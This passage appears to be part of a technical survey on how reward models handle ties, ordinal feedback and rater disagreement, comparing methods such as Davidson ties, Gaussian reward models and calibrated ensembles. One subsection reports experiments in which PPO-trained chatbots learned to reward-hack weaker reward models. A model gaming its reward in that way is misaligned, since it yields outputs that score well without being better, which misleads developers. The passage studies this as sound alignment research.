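Two old extensions of Bradley–Terry have three outcomes instead of two. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe both. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that raters can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α:

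P(A wins) = σ(m − α), P(B wins) = σ(−m − α), and the rest is the probability of a tie.

The Davidson model (1970) makes the probabilities of A winning, B winning and a tie proportional to e^(m/2), e^(−m/2) and 2ν, where m is the margin and ν controls how common ties are. Among raters who have a preference, the share choosing A is still σ(m), so the margin keeps its usual meaning, which it does not in the Rao–Kupper model.

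Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good outputs tie half the time. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| Margin | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 0.85 | 44% / 44% / 12% | 37% / 48% / 16% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

Both models make ties most common between evenly matched replies, unlike the formula Lian and colleagues used to rank emotion systems. Under this version of Davidson's model, two systems of strength 1 would tie 50% of the time, while systems with strengths of 1.9 and 0.1 would tie 30% of the time.

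However, neither model distinguishes a split vote from a tie. As *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) points out, Davidson's model adds a single parameter for how common ties are, and developers normally use one value for the whole dataset. At a margin of 0, every pair gets the same prediction of 25% for each side winning and 50% for a tie. A 5–5 vote without ties and a unanimous tie both fit best at that margin, but the prediction is wrong for both. To distinguish them, the tie parameter would have to vary from pair to pair, so the model would need a second output.

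In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) use language models as judges and ask them how two texts differ. They estimate whether the judge mentions a feature and, if so, which text wins on it. Each feature has its own parameter for how readily the judge mentions it. For emotional replies, "warmth" and "practical advice" could have different tie rates, but two pairs with the same margin on warmth would still have the same tie rate.

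Tie models also change the size of the margin. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that Rao–Kupper is correct and that raters who would have chosen a tie pick at random when the form doesn't allow one. They prove that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model then learns too small a margin. With the settings in the table, a true margin of 3 becomes 2.54, and the margin never shrinks by more than 0.51. They call this a bias, which it is if the margin is meant to measure how far apart the replies are. But a margin of 2.54 correctly predicts that 93% of people would pick A if they had to choose.

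The experiments in both papers provide little evidence about human ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu had two language models label ties in HH-RLHF, a dataset of over 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies. One found 847 ties and the other 3,553, so what counted as a tie depended on the labeller. The researchers also adjusted the margins on the original data, which raised a very small model's accuracy from 53.3%, barely better than guessing, to 60.4%. The adjustment never changes which reply has the higher score, so the gain must come from how training proceeded.

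Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an output by how much its log-probability changes during training. For translation, they treated the two versions with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure as a tie. When they added these pairs to ordinary DPO with the slightly better version as the winner, the translations got worse. The tie models avoided this drop in quality and kept the trained model closer to the original. This is a good reason not to force a winner on near-equal pairs, but the experiments measured translation and summary quality, not calibration.

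### "Slightly better" as a training target

Some developers already ask annotators how much better a reply is, then discard much of the answer. For Llama 3, Meta collected four levels of preference, merged the top two and dropped pairs rated at the other levels. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping every level by giving each one a number. On a five-point scale, "better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. These numbers replace t in the loss above, so for a pair that always receives "slightly better", the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1.

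The method of Liu, Pan and colleagues assumes that the average of the raters' labels equals the share of people who prefer A, which they call the wisdom of the crowd. This assumption fails if raters report how strongly they feel, since everyone may share the same slight preference. They therefore suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that reply. This makes the numbers meaningful, but raters must then predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own, and they may overestimate how many people share their taste.

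Under the assumption, a finer scale reduces label noise without changing the best margin, because only the average label matters with cross-entropy. If 70% of people prefer A, a yes-or-no label has a variance of 0.21. If raters use only the two values nearest 0.7, the variance falls to 0.06 on a three-point scale and 0.01 on a five-point scale. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a related result about Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. It is never higher with ordinal labels than with binary ones, but it may be no lower, since raters may ignore the middle of the scale.

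To test this, they simulated the labels with a large reward model and trained two smaller ones, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a separate benchmark, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact simulated share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

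Most of the gain came from adding a single middle option. On held-out data from the original dataset, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, and the loss against the simulated shares hardly changed (from 0.574 to 0.571 for Llama). Finer labels seem to have improved generalisation more than calibration. The simulated labels satisfy the crowd assumption by construction, so the experiment can't show whether human labels satisfy it too.

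A second experiment varied the proportion of ties among 32,768 training pairs, and adding ties made the models much less overconfident. Without ties, Gemma's loss against the simulated shares was 6.48, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50%. With a quarter of the pairs tied, Gemma's loss fell to 0.60, and Llama's fell from 1.04 to 0.33. Accuracy changed by only a point or two, so the models trained without ties had mostly ranked replies well but with excessive margins. The cause was probably how the researchers chose or labelled the untied pairs. Binary labels alone don't explain it, since the first experiment also used them, drawn at random from the simulated shares, without this problem.

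Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that tie models are unnecessary for rewards, because a reward needs only the overall direction of preference and tie models add parameters to tune. That's reasonable for ranking replies, but ordinal feedback gives "same" a target of 0.5, so it also treats a unanimous vote for "same" like an even split.

### Estimating disagreement without more raters

Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so in 2024 two groups used models to estimate how much raters would disagree. For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF data in different orders. For each pair, they averaged the models' margins in favour of the chosen reply and called the result preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning the models on average favoured the reply the rater had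 rejected.

Wang and colleagues checked the estimates against labels from GPT-4. The original label matched GPT-4's on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the lowest 500. They regarded the bottom 20% of training pairs as mislabeled and the next 20% as ambiguous.

A later version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), compares several ways to use the estimated strength μ:

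- Flipping reverses the label on the weakest pairs, such as the bottom 10%.
- An adaptive margin changes the loss to −log σ(m − μ), which demands a larger gap on strong pairs. There is still no finite best margin.
- Strength-based soft labels use σ(μ) as the target, so the best margin is μ itself.

With the usual loss, validation accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, while label flipping and soft labels kept it stable. GPT-4 Turbo compared the chatbots on 100 harmful prompts and 100 requests for help. The soft-label chatbot beat the ordinarily trained one on 69 harmful prompts and lost on 7. On requests for help, it won 24 and lost 16.

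These results are useful for removing errors, but the method assumes that each pair has one right answer. If 70% of people prefer A, 30% of single votes will be for B, and flipping them erases the disagreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time, according to the paper from January. If the two groups split the same way on each pair and vote independently, at least 24% of votes are minority votes, which is about the share of labels that went against the ten models' scores. Some of the "incorrect" labels were surely mistakes, but many could be sincere preferences. The ten models were also trained on hard labels, so the average margin used for the soft labels may already be too wide.

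Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used synthetic votes instead. Llama 3 70B judged each pair ten times, and they converted the size of its majority into a margin, with 0 for a 5–5 vote, 0.4 for 7–3 and 1 for 10–0. They subtracted this margin from m in the loss, as in the adaptive margin above, so the loss again has no finite minimum. The margin also doesn't depend on which reply the synthetic votes favoured, so if all ten contradict the human label, the loss still uses the largest margin in favour of that label.

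To test the reward model, three people looked at 150 pairs of replies and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each reply. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the reward model and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and the average error fell from 0.263 to 0.234. On prompts with one correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The model improved on the kind of prompt where improvement was expected, but the gain is small for a sample of 150 pairs, and the test used three people's estimates instead of actual votes.

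Some later methods represent disagreement in the model's output. For example, a 2026 model by Fang and colleagues predicts a spread as well as an average score for each reply. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a distribution of scores, which more often has several peaks when raters disagree. Other recent work keeps a single score and changes how training or testing uses it.

### Temperatures for groups with different values

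Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group judgments by the values behind them, such as "justice and rights" or "empathy and helpfulness". Each group k has a learned temperature u_k, and the predicted share for A is

σ((r_A − r_B) / u_k).

A score difference of 1.7 then gives the higher-scoring reply an 85% predicted chance of being preferred in a group with a temperature of 1, and 70% in a group with a temperature of 2. If a judgment belongs to several groups, the model averages their temperatures. Temperature can't represent groups that prefer opposite replies, because dividing the score difference by a positive number never changes which reply scores higher. To represent these groups, the model also adds a learned vector for the group to its representation of the text, so the scores can differ between groups.

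"Calibrated" here means that predicted probabilities match outcomes within each value group. Parappan and Henao sort the predictions into ten bins, compare the predicted probabilities in each bin with the observed frequency of choices, and fit a straight line. Ideally, the line has a slope of 1 and a bias of 0. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, and a slope above 1 indicates underconfidence. The table shows their results on HH-RLHF for seven value groups, with the standard deviation across groups in brackets.

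| Method | Accuracy | Slope | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 61% | 1.13 (0.15) | −0.07 (0.07) |
| Group description added to the input | 61% | 1.20 (0.17) | 0.08 (0.05) |
| Separate output for each group | 63% | 0.96 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| Group vectors and temperatures | 64% | 1.00 (0.06) | 0.00 (0.03) |

Average calibration is excellent, though separate outputs are almost as well calibrated without temperatures. The majority baseline was underconfident. This is consistent with the derivation above, because HH-RLHF has only one choice per pair and a majority filter therefore has little to remove.

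A model can also be well calibrated within a group and still be wrong on individual pairs. Suppose half of a group's pairs split 90–10 and half split 50–50. A model that predicts 70% for all of them matches the overall frequency exactly but is wrong by 20 points on every pair. Detecting such errors requires several votes per pair. The method also has to be given the values that apply before it can make a prediction, which for an emotional-support chatbot requires some information about the user.

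### Training on controlled emotional errors

The most direct test on emotion preferences is by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prefer Reliably*. They trained models to choose between two descriptions of a person's emotional state in a video, using the MER 2026 data without the ties. Each human comparison has only one rejected description, so they made more by editing the preferred one in four ways:

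- replacing the emotion with a different one
- overstating or understating its intensity
- adding a claim that contradicts the video
- removing the evidence from the face, the voice or the words

Qwen3, a text-only language model, planned each edit, and a program changed only the selected phrase. In one description, "criticism or concern" became "empathy or reassurance". Qwen3 then checked the result in a separate pass. These edits added 2,908 training pairs to the 1,618 human ones. Because the two descriptions in each new pair are nearly identical apart from the error, a model can't rely on the style shortcuts that Yang and colleagues found in the original pairs.

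For the largest judge, Qwen3-Omni, the extra pairs raised weighted F1 on the 563 human validation pairs from 77.8 to 79.0. On 944 edited validation pairs, the average rose from 75.0 to 83.9. The score for errors of intensity rose most, from 53.8 (close to guessing) to 71.5. But on the official test sets, the smaller MiniCPM judge's average fell from 76.7 without any training to 75.9 after training with the edited pairs.

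Huang and colleagues then combined three judges with what they call calibrated fusion. Each judge's margin is the difference between its log-probabilities for the two possible answers. Some judges produce much larger margins than others, so a plain average would give those judges more influence. Calibrated fusion divides each judge's margins by their standard deviation across the evaluation set before averaging them across judges.

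"Calibrated" therefore means only that the judges' margins are on a common scale. The procedure doesn't compare them with how often people choose each description, so a fused margin of 0.85 doesn't mean that 70% of people would choose that description. If every judge's margins were ten times as large, the fused margins would stay the same.

| Method | Human validation pairs | Average of two official test sets |
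|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| Majority vote of three judges | 79.0 | 78.5 |
| Average of raw margins | – | 79.3 |
| Average of rescaled margins | 80.3 | 80.2 |

Keeping the margins was better than counting the judges' votes. Rescaling the margins gave a modest gain of 0.9 points on the test sets, or roughly eight more correct answers out of 894.

The edited pairs could make overconfidence worse on ambiguous clips. Training treats the preferred description as a hard label and every edited one as wrong. For the clip that five raters called angry and three called sad, an edit could change anger to sadness in the description, and the model would learn to reject what three in ten raters heard. Qwen3 wouldn't catch this, because it checked only the text, not the video. Huang and colleagues plan to have people review the pairs and filter out ambiguous ones. For a reward model,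 it would be better to have several people judge those pairs and train on their votes.

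## Training a reward model that predicts a range of scores

A reward model that gives each reply a single score can't represent that half the raters love a reply and the other half dislike it. One remedy is to predict a range of scores that is wider when raters disagree more. But data that records only which of two replies a rater preferred provides very little information about how wide the range should be.

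### How standard models treat split votes

Zhang and colleagues studied this with two general chatbot datasets for which they had every rater's answer. In MultiPref, four raters compared the replies in each of about 10,000 pairs. They could choose a tie, or mark one reply as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences by treating a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

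A pair has a split vote if raters preferred opposite replies and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 had split votes. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it never saw many of these cases.

The table shows the most common causes, apart from disputes about refusals. A single disagreement can have several causes.

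| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In one MultiPref example, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply uses 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other uses 53 to say that it depends on the person. Raters of emotional replies probably disagree about length too, but the list of reasons for disagreement has no category for wanting sympathy instead of advice.

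Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Some used the Bradley–Terry loss, and others learned to predict each reply's rating from 1 to 5. One rating model, trained on aggregated labels, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 when some raters significantly preferred one reply and others significantly preferred the other. It was clearly smaller, at 0.86, only when raters agreed on a tie. The model could partly identify replies that people found equally good, but it scored pairs with strong disagreement much like pairs with an agreed winner.

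Zhang and colleagues used the size of the gap between a pair's two scores to predict which pairs had strongly split votes. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen split pair is ranked as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The single-score models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, whether trained on aggregated labels or on every label. Nemotron, a much larger public reward model, scored 0.40 on MultiPref.

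A value below 0.5 means that split pairs tended to have the larger gaps. This is probably because replies that divide people often differ in obvious ways, as the two necklace answers do, and a reward model that has learned to favour one style gives such pairs a large gap.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. On MultiPref, a standard judging prompt produced a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. On ambiguous requests, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to replies that asked what the user meant. Training on such scores would do little to encourage a chatbot to ask how someone feels when their emotion is unclear.

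### A mean and a spread for each reply

Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model outputs two numbers for each reply, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, or spread. It treats each rater's opinion of the reply as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. On a pair, the rater's answer depends on the difference between the draw for reply A and the draw for reply B:

- between −0.5 and 0.5, the rater answers "tied"
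- from 0.5 to 1.5, "A is slightly better"
- 1.5 or more, "A is significantly better"

Negative differences work the same way in favour of B. The table shows the answers that the model would predict for three pairs.

| Average difference | Spread of the difference | A significantly | A slightly | Tied | B slightly | B significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
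| 0 | 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 40% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 11% |

A single-score model would give the first two pairs the same margin of 0, but a model that predicts a range of scores distinguishes the near-unanimous tie in the first pair from the split in the second, where 40% of raters are on each side. Training adjusts the means and spreads to bring the predicted shares of the five answers close to the raters' actual shares, as measured by KL divergence.

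The spread of the difference isn't determined by the two replies' own spreads alone. Suppose both replies give blunt advice, and A is slightly better worded. Each has a spread of 2, because some raters dislike bluntness, and A's mean is higher by 0.5. If the two draws were independent, only 57% of raters would prefer A. In reality nearly everyone might, because a rater who dislikes bluntness marks both replies down. Zhang and colleagues therefore include a correlation ρ, which makes the spread of the difference

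√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

They set ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. They use ρ only in training because new pairs have no votes to calculate it from. They flag a new pair as likely to split raters when its means are close and its spreads are large.

For HelpSteer2 they also trained a five-class model, which predicts the share of raters who would give a reply each score from 1 to 5. They measure divisiveness by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. If the model predicts that 40% of raters would give a reply a 1 and another 40% a 5, the result is 0.16. It is 0 if the model predicts that everyone would give the reply a 3. It is also 0 if the model predicts half 2s and half 4s, because the measure detects disagreement only when the model predicts both 1s and 5s.

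| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, all five answers | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-class | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

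The mean-variance model trained on all five answers predicts preferences as well as Bradley–Terry and is better at identifying pairs on which annotators disagree. The version trained only on which response won is an earlier method by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. It does not use ties or the strength of preferences, and it assumes that the two responses' scores are drawn independently. Its accuracy was far lower, so much of the benefit seems to come from the richer labels and how the model uses them, not just from adding a second output.

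At the best AUROC, 0.648, the model ranks a split pair above an agreed one only about 65% of the time. That is useful for choosing which items to send to more raters, but too weak to treat the predicted spread for a particular reply as a reliable measure of how much people disagree about it.

Zhang and colleagues also used the five-class model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse and 8 were underspecified. Both are plausible sources of disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report how common such prompts are in the rest of WildBench.

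### Why comparisons leave the scale open

Most preference data record only which reply won. If the two draws are independent, a model with means and spreads then predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It converts the ratio in brackets to a probability, as the sigmoid does for the margin in Bradley–Terry. Fang and colleagues call this a Gaussian reward model and prove that comparisons alone can't determine its means and spreads.

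Suppose reply A has a mean of 0.52 and a spread of 0.8, and reply B has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.6. The model divides the difference between the means, 0.52, by √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1, and from this ratio it predicts that 70% of raters prefer A. Doubling all four numbers raises the difference to 1.04 and the denominator to 2, so the ratio and the prediction stay the same. Collecting more votes can't show which set of numbers is right, because both sets predict the same votes.

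Bradley–Terry doesn't have this problem because it fixes the size of the noise in advance, so only the overall level of its scores is arbitrary.

The problem is worse when raters only compare replies that answer the same prompt. A developer could then double the means and spreads for one prompt and triple them for another without changing any predicted preference. So a spread of 2 for a reply to an angry speaker doesn't necessarily indicate more disagreement than a spread of 1 for a reply to a sad speaker.

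A single pair provides even less information about the spreads. Swapping the spreads of 0.8 and 0.6 also leaves the prediction at 70%, so the vote doesn't show which reply divides people more. If the means are equal, the prediction is 50% whatever the spreads are. The model therefore can't distinguish a pair that splits people evenly from a pair of equally good replies, and neither can a single-score model. The model can learn spreads only indirectly, from patterns across many pairs.

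Ties and strengths of preference help because Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 set a scale for measuring the spread of the difference. In the second row of the earlier table, doubling that spread from 2 to 4 would cut the predicted share of ties from 20% to 10%, and the raters' answers could show which share is closer to the truth.

### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with judgments of single replies. They set two quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which divide replies into bad, middling and good. Let q₁ be the probability that an opinion of the reply is above the lower threshold and q₂ the probability that it is above the upper one. If z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), then

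σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a chatbot gives a grieving user blunt advice. Of the people who read it, 31% find it bad, 38% middling and 31% good. This makes q₁ 0.69 and q₂ 0.31, so z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5. The spread is 2 / 1 = 2 and the mean is −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.

A bland reply that 2% find bad, 96% middling and 2% good also has a mean of 0, but its spread is only about 0.5. If people compared the two replies directly, the Gaussian model would predict a 50–50 vote, so the vote would not show how the replies differ.

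The thresholds should be neither too close together nor too extreme. Fang and colleagues show that nearby thresholds produce almost the same answers, and a threshold that nearly every reply passes adds little information.

The method also assumes that opinions have a single peak. If 45% of people found a reply bad, 10% middling and 45% good, the formula would give a spread of about 8. With no one in the middle, z₁ and z₂ would be equal and no finite spread would fit. A normal distribution therefore poorly describes opinions of the replies that divide people most sharply.

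In a simulation with known means and spreads, the thresholds let the model recover both. Even when 40% of the threshold labels were wrong, it did better than the model without thresholds.

The experiments on real preferences are less convincing about disagreement because the threshold labels came from other models, not human raters. In one version, an existing Skywork reward model scored every reply. In two others, DeepSeek language models rated each reply on six qualities, including factual correctness and clarity but not empathy. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores, so each reply received one fixed label.

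A fixed label can't show how opinions vary. If the labelling model always labels a reply good, the threshold loss is lowest when the reward model assigns a probability near 1 to the reply being good, which favours a small spread even if people disagree. The learned spread may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to predict the labelling model's output. The comparison votes still contain human disagreement, but Fang and colleagues discarded every pair with a tied vote, including the 2–2 splits.

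The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref. RewardBench is the benchmark from the ordinal-feedback experiments, and PPE-P is another set of pairwise preferences. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared gap between 1 and the model's probability for the preferred reply. A model that always answers 50% would score 0.25.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
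|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 72.6% | 0.203 | 60.4% | 0.234 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 0.244 | 59.9% | 0.275 |
| Gaussian, no thresholds | 78.3% | 0.178 | 60.9% | 0.233 |
| Gaussian, Skywork thresholds | 82.9% | 0.151 | 61.3% | 0.228 |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds | 83.1% | 0.158 | 61.0% | 0.230 |

Majority labels gave the worst probabilities on both benchmarks. The thresholds helped considerably on RewardBench but only slightly on PPE-P. With HelpSteer2 as training data, the gain on RewardBench mostly disappeared. Accuracy was 88.2% without thresholds and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them.

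Some of the gain probably comes from learning from a stronger model, since the Skywork model that supplied the labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above every model in the table. A fairer test would also give a Bradley–Terry model the same quality labels, but Fang and colleagues didn't include one. Both benchmarks also mark one reply in each pair as better, so a lower Brier score doesn't show that a model's probabilities match the share of people who prefer each reply.

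### Reward hacking during training

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still be a poor target for training, because a chatbot can learn to produce outputs that score highly but aren't better. This is called reward hacking. To test for it, Fang and colleagues trained a small chatbot on 20,000 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, using reward models trained on MultiPref. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, then scored the chatbot's replies to 500 other prompts in place of human judges.

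Chatbots trained with majority labels or with the Gaussian model without thresholds quickly got worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Those trained with thresholds stayed stable and scored well throughout. Before PPO, the majority-label model, the vote-share model and the Gaussian model without thresholds were about equally good at picking the best of several sampled replies, so that test didn't predict which models would make the chatbot worse.

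Exaggerated margins plausibly explain why models trained on majority labels degraded quickly, since a small stylistic change can then earn a large reward. Fang and colleagues don't list the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares among those that quickly degraded. Soft labels may therefore provide some protection without a second output, although the evidence is a single experiment with another model as the judge.

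They also tried penalising the spread. Instead of the mean, the reward can be a low quantile of the predicted opinions,

μ + Φ⁻¹(q)σ.

With q at 0.25, this is μ − 0.67σ. The blunt reply to the grieving user would score −1.35 and the bland one −0.34, even though their means are equal. Using lower quantiles to choose the best of several samples produced replies that UltraRM scored more highly. For emotional support, the choice is less clear. A low quantile sensibly penalizes replies that many people would find hurtful, but it could also teach a chatbot to be bland with everyone, including people who would have welcomed directness.

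### Probabilities for nine scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the normal distribution with separate probabilities for the scores 1 to 9. The researchers ask a language model to rate a reply, read off the probabilities it gives to the nine digits as its next word, and rescale them to add up to 1. If p_A(s) is the probability that reply A gets score s, then

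P(A preferred to B) = Σ p_A(s) × P(B scores below s),

with the sum running over the nine scores. Training makes this probability high for the reply that raters chose.

A model that predicts a separate probability for each of nine scores can represent a distribution with two peaks. If half of people would give a blunt reply an 8 and half would give it a 2, the model can assign half the probability to each score. Compared with a bland reply that everyone scores 5, the blunt reply would score higher half the time.

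A model that can represent a split among raters won't necessarily learn it. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B. The model fits this if B always scores 5 while A scores 8 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3. It fits equally well if A always scores 5 while B scores 2 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the loss is lowest when A always scores above B, so the model learns nothing about the disagreement. The limited range still caps the difference between two average scores at 8, whereas a Bradley–Terry margin can grow without limit.

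The researchers label replies bad (1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9) to give the scores an absolute meaning. For a good reply paired with a bad one, they first tried rewarding any combination in which the good reply scores 7–9 and the bad one scores 1–3. This treats all nine combinations equally, so training doesn't push the good reply's score from 7 towards 9. Their final method, region flooding tuning, extends the rewarded area into a triangle so that training again pushes the two scores apart.

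GPT-4o supplied most of the quality labels for the general data. Six human experts judged the replies in the role-play conversations, which are the closest material to emotional dialogue, and a label counted only if at least two experts agreed. The table shows results after training on a mix of both kinds of data. The overall score is the average of pairwise accuracy and three measures of how well a model picks the best and worst of several replies.

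| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.8% | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry, pairs weighted by quality gap | 75.3% | 67.9 |
| Nine scores, preferences only | 74.4% | 68.1 |
| Nine scores with quality labels | 75.8% | 70.2 |

The second and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because both models use the quality labels. They differ by only half a point in pairwise accuracy, so most of the gain in pairwise accuracy comes from the labels, not the nine-score output. The nine-score output helps more when choosing among several replies.

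The researchers also report a calibration error of 5.2% on RewardBench, compared with 26.7% for the baseline Qwen2.5-32B model. But they measured calibration against verified quality labels, not against the share of people who held each opinion. A model could therefore have a low calibration error and still be overconfident about a reply that people disagree on.

Their distinction between error and disagreement has the same limitation. They count a pair as an error if the preferred reply has the lower quality label, such as "normal" when the rejected reply is "good". They removed these pairs, which made up fewer than 0.1% of the total. They count a pair as a disagreement if one rater labels the replies "good" and "normal" while another labels them "good" and "bad". Both raters favour the same reply and differ only about how much better it is.

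This distinction doesn't account for raters who prefer opposite replies. If seven of ten raters prefer reply A, the pair is recorded with A as the winner. One of the other three might sincerely call A normal and B good, but that label would count as an error under the rule. To apply the method to emotional replies, a developer should check each rater's quality labels against that rater's own choice, not the majority's.

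In each of these designs, the final reward also has to reflect the spread of scores. The researchers use the average of the nine scores as the reward, so the blunt reply that people score 2 or 8 and the bland one that everyone scores 5 both receive a 5. They propose, as future work, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, which would raise the same concern about blandness as Fang and colleagues' low quantiles.

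### Several reward models that vote

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains several single-score models that rank replies differently, rather than one model that predicts a range of scores. Each model has a weight, and the predicted share of people who prefer reply A to reply B is the total weight of the models that score A higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated to within ε if the squared difference between the predicted and true shares averages at most ε across pairs of replies. For the running example, two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are enough if the first scores A higher and the second scores B higher.

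The researchers prove that an ensemble needs only on the order of 1/ε members to achieve an average squared error of ε. If each rater's preferences correspond to some reward function, a developer could in principle pick k raters at random, as in an opinion poll, and use their reward functions. On a pair where a share p of people prefer A, the expected squared error of the ensemble's estimate of p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). An ensemble of 25 members can therefore achieve an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of about ten percentage points. The number of members needed doesn't depend on the size of the population.

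This proves that a small ensemble exists, but nobody observes the raters' reward functions, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). The researchers therefore build one step by step:

1. Train a first reward model on the vote shares.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the raters' share to get the remaining error.
3. Train another reward model to predict that error.
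4. Add it to the ensemble, readjust all the weights to minimise the squared error, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A in a pair, but the first model predicts that 100% will. The remaining error is −0.3. The second model's output can't be negative, so the closest it can get to −0.3 is 0, which means strongly favouring B. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the ensemble then predicts 70% for A, exactly matching the raters.

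The experiments used eight reward models per dataset on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, whose "raters" are ten other reward models. On new prompts, groups of two to four models often beat the best possible single model that always picks the majority's choice. Using more than about six models brought little further gain.

That comparison favors the ensemble more than it may seem. On a 70–30 pair, a single model that votes for A has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09, however good it is. But a Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 0.85 predicts 70% and has no error. The experiment shows that the ensemble represents disagreement better than a single hard vote, but not that it predicts vote shares better than an ordinary reward model trained on soft labels.

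The main advantage of an ensemble is that each member scores replies by one consistent set of preferences. In the earlier example of replies that offer only sympathy (A), only advice (B) or some of each (C), half of people rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. An ensemble can have one member for each half, and developers can use each member to train a separate chatbot.

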